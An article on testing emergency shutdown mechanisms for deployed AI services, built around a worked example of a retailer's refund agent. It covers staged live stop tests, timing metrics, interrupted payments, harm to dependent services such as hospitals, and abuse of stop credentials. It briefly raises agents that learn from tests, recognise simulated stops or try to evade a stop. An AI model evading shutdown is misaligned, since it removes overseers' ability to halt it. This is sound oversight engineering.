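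Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or in judging people's credit. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to delay them.

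The requirement for a safe state usefully covers part of what happens after the stop. A refund agent that halts halfway through a payment, for example, has not stopped safely. The Act also requires makers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, and a thorough maker would include the stop button in those tests. But Article 14 sets no interval for testing the button again once the system is in service, whereas the EU's rules for trading firms require annual tests of the kill function.

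## A staged live test of an AI service and its risks

### Where the reactor comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison with a reactor works well for the shutdown equipment, because in both cases it can fail unnoticed while idle and needs much the same tests.

The reactor comparison fits the system being stopped less well. A reactor has one core in a known place, and it is safe once the rods are in and the cooling works. An AI service can run as thousands of copies on many machines, so, as Axios points out, no single switch turns it off. Stopping the refund agent may leave a refund half paid, and customers still need answers. An agent may also learn from the tests, unlike control rods.

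Having many copies makes an emergency shutdown harder, because the operator has to find them all, but it makes testing easier. Unlike a reactor operator, who can't scram just part of a core, the retailer can stop one copy while the others keep serving customers.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of how a developer could withdraw a model by degrees, by blocking certain users, limiting how many requests the model accepts, removing some of its abilities, forbidding high-stakes uses or shutting it down completely. These measures only work while the developer controls access to the model, so they don't cover models that anyone can download. Some products now offer similar choices. According to Axios, MuleSoft's kill switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. Each of these stops is a separate mechanism that could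 have its own faults, so the retailer can't infer from a working session-level stop that the account-level one works too.

Calls for exercises have mostly focused on the people who would respond to an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that AI developers set up escalation protocols and test them in regular training exercises. It also finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

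A company could do much of this as a table-top exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop, but not that the stop command contains the wrong agent name.

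### What to measure

The retailer should decide what to measure before the first test, because it can't easily reconstruct the times afterwards.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Alert to decision | Time from the monitor's alert until a person or an automatic rule settles on a stop |
| Command to last action | Time from the stop order until the agent's last action in any outside system |
| Continuing activity | Every action after the stop order, and every process still running an hour later |
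| Incomplete transactions | Refunds on which the retailer's records and the payment system's records disagree |
| Fallback performance | Cases that staff finish per hour, their error rate and the longest wait |
| Time to restart safely | Time from the decision to restart until the agent carries its full load with no backlog and no more errors than before |

Suppose a malfunctioning agent makes one bad payment every ten seconds. It makes 72 in the 12 minutes the engineer takes to decide to stop it, 18 in the three minutes the engineer takes to log in and send the command, and four in the 40 seconds before the payments stop. Halving the time the command takes to work would prevent two bad payments, while halving the decision time would prevent 36.

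The 40-second figure should come from the payment system's log, and that system's clock has to match the one that records the stop order. If the two clocks can differ by up to 30 seconds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 70 seconds.

A real outage shows why it is useful to time each stage separately. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Anthropic's status page entries for 3 September 2026, when many users couldn't reach Claude. Anthropic began investigating at 13:26 UTC and identified the cause at 13:41, but didn't roll out the fix until 16:06. Diagnosis took 15 minutes and the repair nearly two and a half hours, so faster diagnosis would have helped very little. The entries don't include the time of the first failed request, so outsiders can't tell how quickly Anthropic noticed the problem.

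Restarting safely takes longer than getting the agent to answer again. OpenAI's services also had trouble that morning, and Cornelißen reports that some users of its coding tool, Codex, had to pair their mobile devices again afterwards. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists prompts, settings, reference data and identity systems among the things a business may have to recover besides the model. The retailer could check these by giving the restarted agent 50 old refund cases with known answers before it serves any customers.

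Restart times from drills will usually be too optimistic, because the retailer already knows that nothing was wrong with the agent. After a real malfunction, someone has to find the cause first, and O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Five stages for the refund agent

Suppose 100 refund cases arrive every hour. The agent runs in two regions and can handle up to 65 cases an hour in each, and staff can handle another 40 by hand. The retailer needs the real figures to decide how large a test can safely be.

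| Stage | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | When to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert and paging | An alert reaches someone who is able and willing to decide | Whether the stop command works | A real alert arrives, or the planted refund gets past the payment system's check |
| 2. One session | The command reaches the right session and its payments end | Whether 200 sessions would stop together | Another session stops, or the chosen one is still paying after 60 seconds |
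| 3. 5% of traffic for an hour | The retailer can stop a chosen group and pass its cases to staff | Whether staff could take everyone's cases | A customer waits more than 15 minutes, or errors rise among the other 95% |
| 4. One region | The other region and staff can carry the load | Whether one fault could disable both regions | The backlog reaches 20 cases, or the other region slows down |
| 5. Full trip test for 30 minutes | The whole path from command to restart works under a normal load | Whether it works on a malfunctioning agent or in a long outage | The backlog reaches 60 cases, or any payment leaves after 60 seconds |

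If a test is aborted because customers are waiting too long, the retailer should restore the service. If it is aborted because the agent is still making payments, restoring the service would make things worse. This is a real emergency, so staff should stop the agent by another route and keep it off until they know why the first route failed.

**Alert and paging.** The tester adds a fake refund with no matching order to the data that the monitor reads, and marks the refund so that the payment system will reject it. The on-call engineer isn't told about the drill in advance. The engineer decides what to do and says which command to send, and the tester then reveals the drill before any command is sent.

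Some of these tests should happen at night. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts down the model without asking them because the written plan allows it. By testing at night, the retailer can find out whether its engineer has the same authority and is willing to use it.

To test stopping a single session, the tester picks one that is processing a small refund, because an idle session would be too easy to stop. The retailer should try the cooperative and enforced stops separately. It should also watch the neighbouring sessions, because a stop can break those too, as the AWS customer found.

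The test on 5% of traffic affects only about five cases an hour, too few for Netflix's method of statistically comparing two groups of users. The retailer will have to check each case by hand, which is easy with five. A developer whose model receives a million requests an hour would have 50,000 in the test group and could use Netflix's method.

The retailer should sometimes choose the group by a trait such as country or payment method instead of at random. A real order might cover only such a group, and the test would check whether the retailer can single it out, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026.

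With one region stopped, the other can handle 65 of the 100 cases and staff can handle 40, which leaves room for only five more. If customers confused by the change contact the retailer again and add 10% to the load, a backlog will grow.

This stage can also expose a conflict between reliability and safety. Engineers often design a service to restart lost work automatically in another region. That is useful after a power failure, but after an emergency shutdown it could soon restart the malfunctioning agent. New cases should move to the other region, but the stopped sessions should not resume there unless someone approves it.

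A **full trip test** is least disruptive during a planned model replacement, when the old model has to stop anyway. Staff stop the model through the emergency path instead of the usual update tool, then handle all the cases themselves for half an hour.

If the new model starts immediately afterwards and errors appear, the retailer won't know whether the restart or the new model caused them. It can avoid this by briefly restarting the old model first. It should then repeat the one-session test on the new model, because the full trip test gives little evidence of how the new model would respond to a stop. If the supplier replaces the model every three or four months, full trip tests will be about as far apart as the 115-day interval in the earlier calculations.

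The retailer should move to the next stage only after fixing any faults and repeating the test that found them. A major change, such as a new payment system, is a reason to start again from the first stage.

### Harm to customers and dependent services

#### Interrupted transactions

When the agent pays a refund, it first instructs the payment system and then records the payment. If the stop comes between the two steps, the restarted agent may find no record and pay again.

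A live test will rarely catch this. If a case takes five minutes, about eight are open at any time. If the gap between payment and record lasts two seconds, a full trip test has about a 6% chance of catching one of those cases in the gap. The retailer would need about 18 such tests on average to see it once. In a simulation, engineers can stop the agent in the gap every time.

The remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment system refuse a second payment for the same number. After every stop, someone should compare the two sets of records and finish any incomplete refunds by hand.

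#### Hospitals and other dependent services

The refund agent mainly affects the retailer's own customers. A company that supplies a model to thousands of businesses may not know what depends on the model, so a test could stop something much more important than refunds.

The clearest evidence of the risks comes from an accident unrelated to AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to medical scans and systems for monitoring unborn babies.

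Tully and colleagues measured whether the services were reachable over the internet, not whether patients came to harm. Most of the hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Staff had to repair each affected computer by hand, so withdrawing the update didn't end the disruption. A ten-minute test of an AI service could likewise disrupt customers for much longer than ten minutes.

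O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and write them into contracts. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or people. The developer can then exempt these customers from the general test and test each one separately, at a time when a hospital, for example, has extra staff ready. The contracts should also allow for tests, because a strict promise of availability would discourage testing. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such promises could also pressure a developer to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

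Some customers are already preparing:

- Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before launching the tool.
- A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes companies that ask their suppliers for similar controls in contracts. The lawyer adds that large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI features in its software. Such a company couldn't warn its AI supplier that it needs an exemption.
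- With several shutdown bills before the US Congress, McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to have a plan for losing their AI tools.

A fallback that relies on people needs practice too. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports concern that clinicians may lose skills as they come to rely on AI. In Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark*, a clinician describes a simple exercise for a similar problem with electronic records. The clinician keeps notes on paper while a supervisor keeps them electronically, and the two sometimes swap afterwards. Patients still have electronic records throughout, so the hospital can repeat the exercise as often as it likes.

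Backup equipment should be separate from whatever it replaces. Parkview Health keeps a copy of its patient records in an independent system that staff can reach from a phone over the mobile network, according to *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* in Becker's Hospital Review. Staff should still be able to reach the copy if the hospital's own network fails, though a fault in the data sent to both systems could affect both.

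#### Overloaded fallbacks

While the refund agent is completely stopped, 100 cases arrive each hour and staff finish 40, so the backlog grows by 60 an hour. After the restart, the agent can handle 30 more cases an hour than usual. A 30-minute test creates a backlog of 30 cases, which takes an hour to clear. A three-hour outage would create a backlog of 180, which would take six hours to clear if the staff went back to their normal work.

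The retailer could switch to a rival AI service instead, but rival services can fail at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and no public information confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that losing all three services at once is unusual.

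A rival may also become overloaded if many customers switch to it at once. A large supplier's full trip test could cause this, which is a good reason to stop one region or group of customers at a time. The retailer's safest last resort is one that needs no AI, such as a web form that records the complaint and promises an answer the next day.

#### Surges on restart

After a 30-minute stop, the 30 waiting cases might all start at once, on top of the eight or so that are normally open. The order database and payment system would then have to handle more than four times their usual number of open cases. Programs that automatically resend unanswered requests could increase the load further.

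The monitor might also misclassify the burst of refunds as a malfunction and cause a spurious trip just after the restart. A good remedy is to release the waiting cases gradually and make programs wait for random periods before trying again. Raising the monitor's threshold for an hour would be worse, because it would weaken the protection when the retailer knows least about the agent's condition.

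### Harm to the shutdown path itself

#### Access that attackers could abuse

Anyone who can run a stop test can also stop the service, so an attacker with stolen test credentials could easily disrupt the business. Exempting some customers is risky too. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company considers leaving a dangerous model available to a list of trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could take over their accounts.

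The retailer should use the same credentials for tests as for real stops, since a separate set would give attackers another target and leave the real set untested. Many people can be allowed to make narrow stops, because mistakenly stopping one session does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which let any worker pause the production line. Stopping the whole service might require a second person's approval, provided that someone who can give it is always available at short notice.

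Exempt customers need their own stop, so that an attacker who takes over a hospital's account doesn't gain permanent access. Outside specialists can also look for weaknesses. Axios reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

#### Staff who assume every alarm is a drill

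If about 99% of stops are drills, as in the earlier example, an engineer may start to treat every alarm as a drill. Fire crews have a similar problem. The Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* describes a crew going to its third automatic fire alarm of the shift at the same shopping mall. The crew is sure the alarm is false but has to respond anyway.

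The retailer needs the same rule. An engineer should respond to every alert as if it were real until the test leader confirms the drill through a separate channel. A "this is a drill" message shouldn't be enough, since an attacker or the agent could send one. Most tests don't need to page anyone, so the retailer can stop one session every week but test the on-call engineer only a few times a year.

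The retailer's monitors should raise alerts as usual during a shutdown test, because the alert is part of the path being tested. Security teams often set monitors to ignore approved tests to reduce unnecessary alerts, but here the retailer should instead label the records as test records afterwards.

#### A path left disabled

To test whether revoking the credentials works, the retailer has to turn off the message that asks the agent to stop. If nobody turns it back on, the retailer loses one of its two ways to stop the agent and may not notice until the next test.

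The retailer can borrow the rules for a reactor's bypass by adding a visible warning and a setting that expires automatically after an hour or so. At the end of every test, a second person should use each route to stop one session. This check also reveals other mistakes, such as credentials restored with the wrong permissions.

### Should AI operators stop live services on purpose?

The best argument for live tests is that without them, a shutdown path will get its first full test in an emergency. Some faults appear only at full scale, as with the water in Browns Ferry's pipework. Others arise between organisations, such as Anthropic, Amazon and Notion in the withdrawal of Fable 5, and no single company can build a realistic copy of all their systems. A model may also recognise that a stop is simulated.

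Live tests may also be less disruptive than operators fear. Claude's outage on 3 September lasted almost as long as six 30-minute tests. A service whose customers already tolerate outages like that can probably handle a short, planned stop with staff standing by. Operators can also learn from accidental outages, but these mostly test the fallback and the restart, and rarely show whether the stop command works.

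Supporters of simulation and partial tests also have a good case. A full trip test always interrupts customers, but it may find nothing. Engineers can find many serious faults, such as Knight Capital's missing counter or the two-second gap in the refund process, on a copy of the service. Some tests would be irresponsible on a live service. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that its stop holds even if an agent tries to evade it. Checking this would mean making an agent try to evade the stop, which nobody should do with an agent that has access to real money.

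AI operators also have very little data on how often live stop tests go wrong. Most of them lack the failure records and stable equipment that let reactor operators rely on partial tests, so they have more to learn from a full trip test. I think this weakens the argument that it would be reckless for AI companies to run full trips routinely when reactor operators, after decades of experience, avoid full trips from power.

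Live tests that go as far as a full stop suit services that can do harm quickly but can pause without much damage. Examples include the refund agent, agents that write code, and agents in internal experiments such as OpenAI's hacking evaluations.

Stopping an entire live AI system that monitors patients or helps send out ambulances could injure people. The operator should rely mostly on simulations and partial tests, and stop the live system at one site at a time while staff there are already doing the work by hand. A company that supplies a general-purpose model needs both approaches. It can stop sessions, accounts and regions live, and save full trip tests for models it is about to retire, with separate arrangements for hospitals and similar customers.

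The hardest case is a service whose stopping for even 15 minutes would cause serious harm. Its operator has a good reason not to run a full trip test, but would have the same reason to hesitate in an emergency. More simulation won't remove that reason, so the operator needs a better fallback or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for some uses, a smaller role for the AI.
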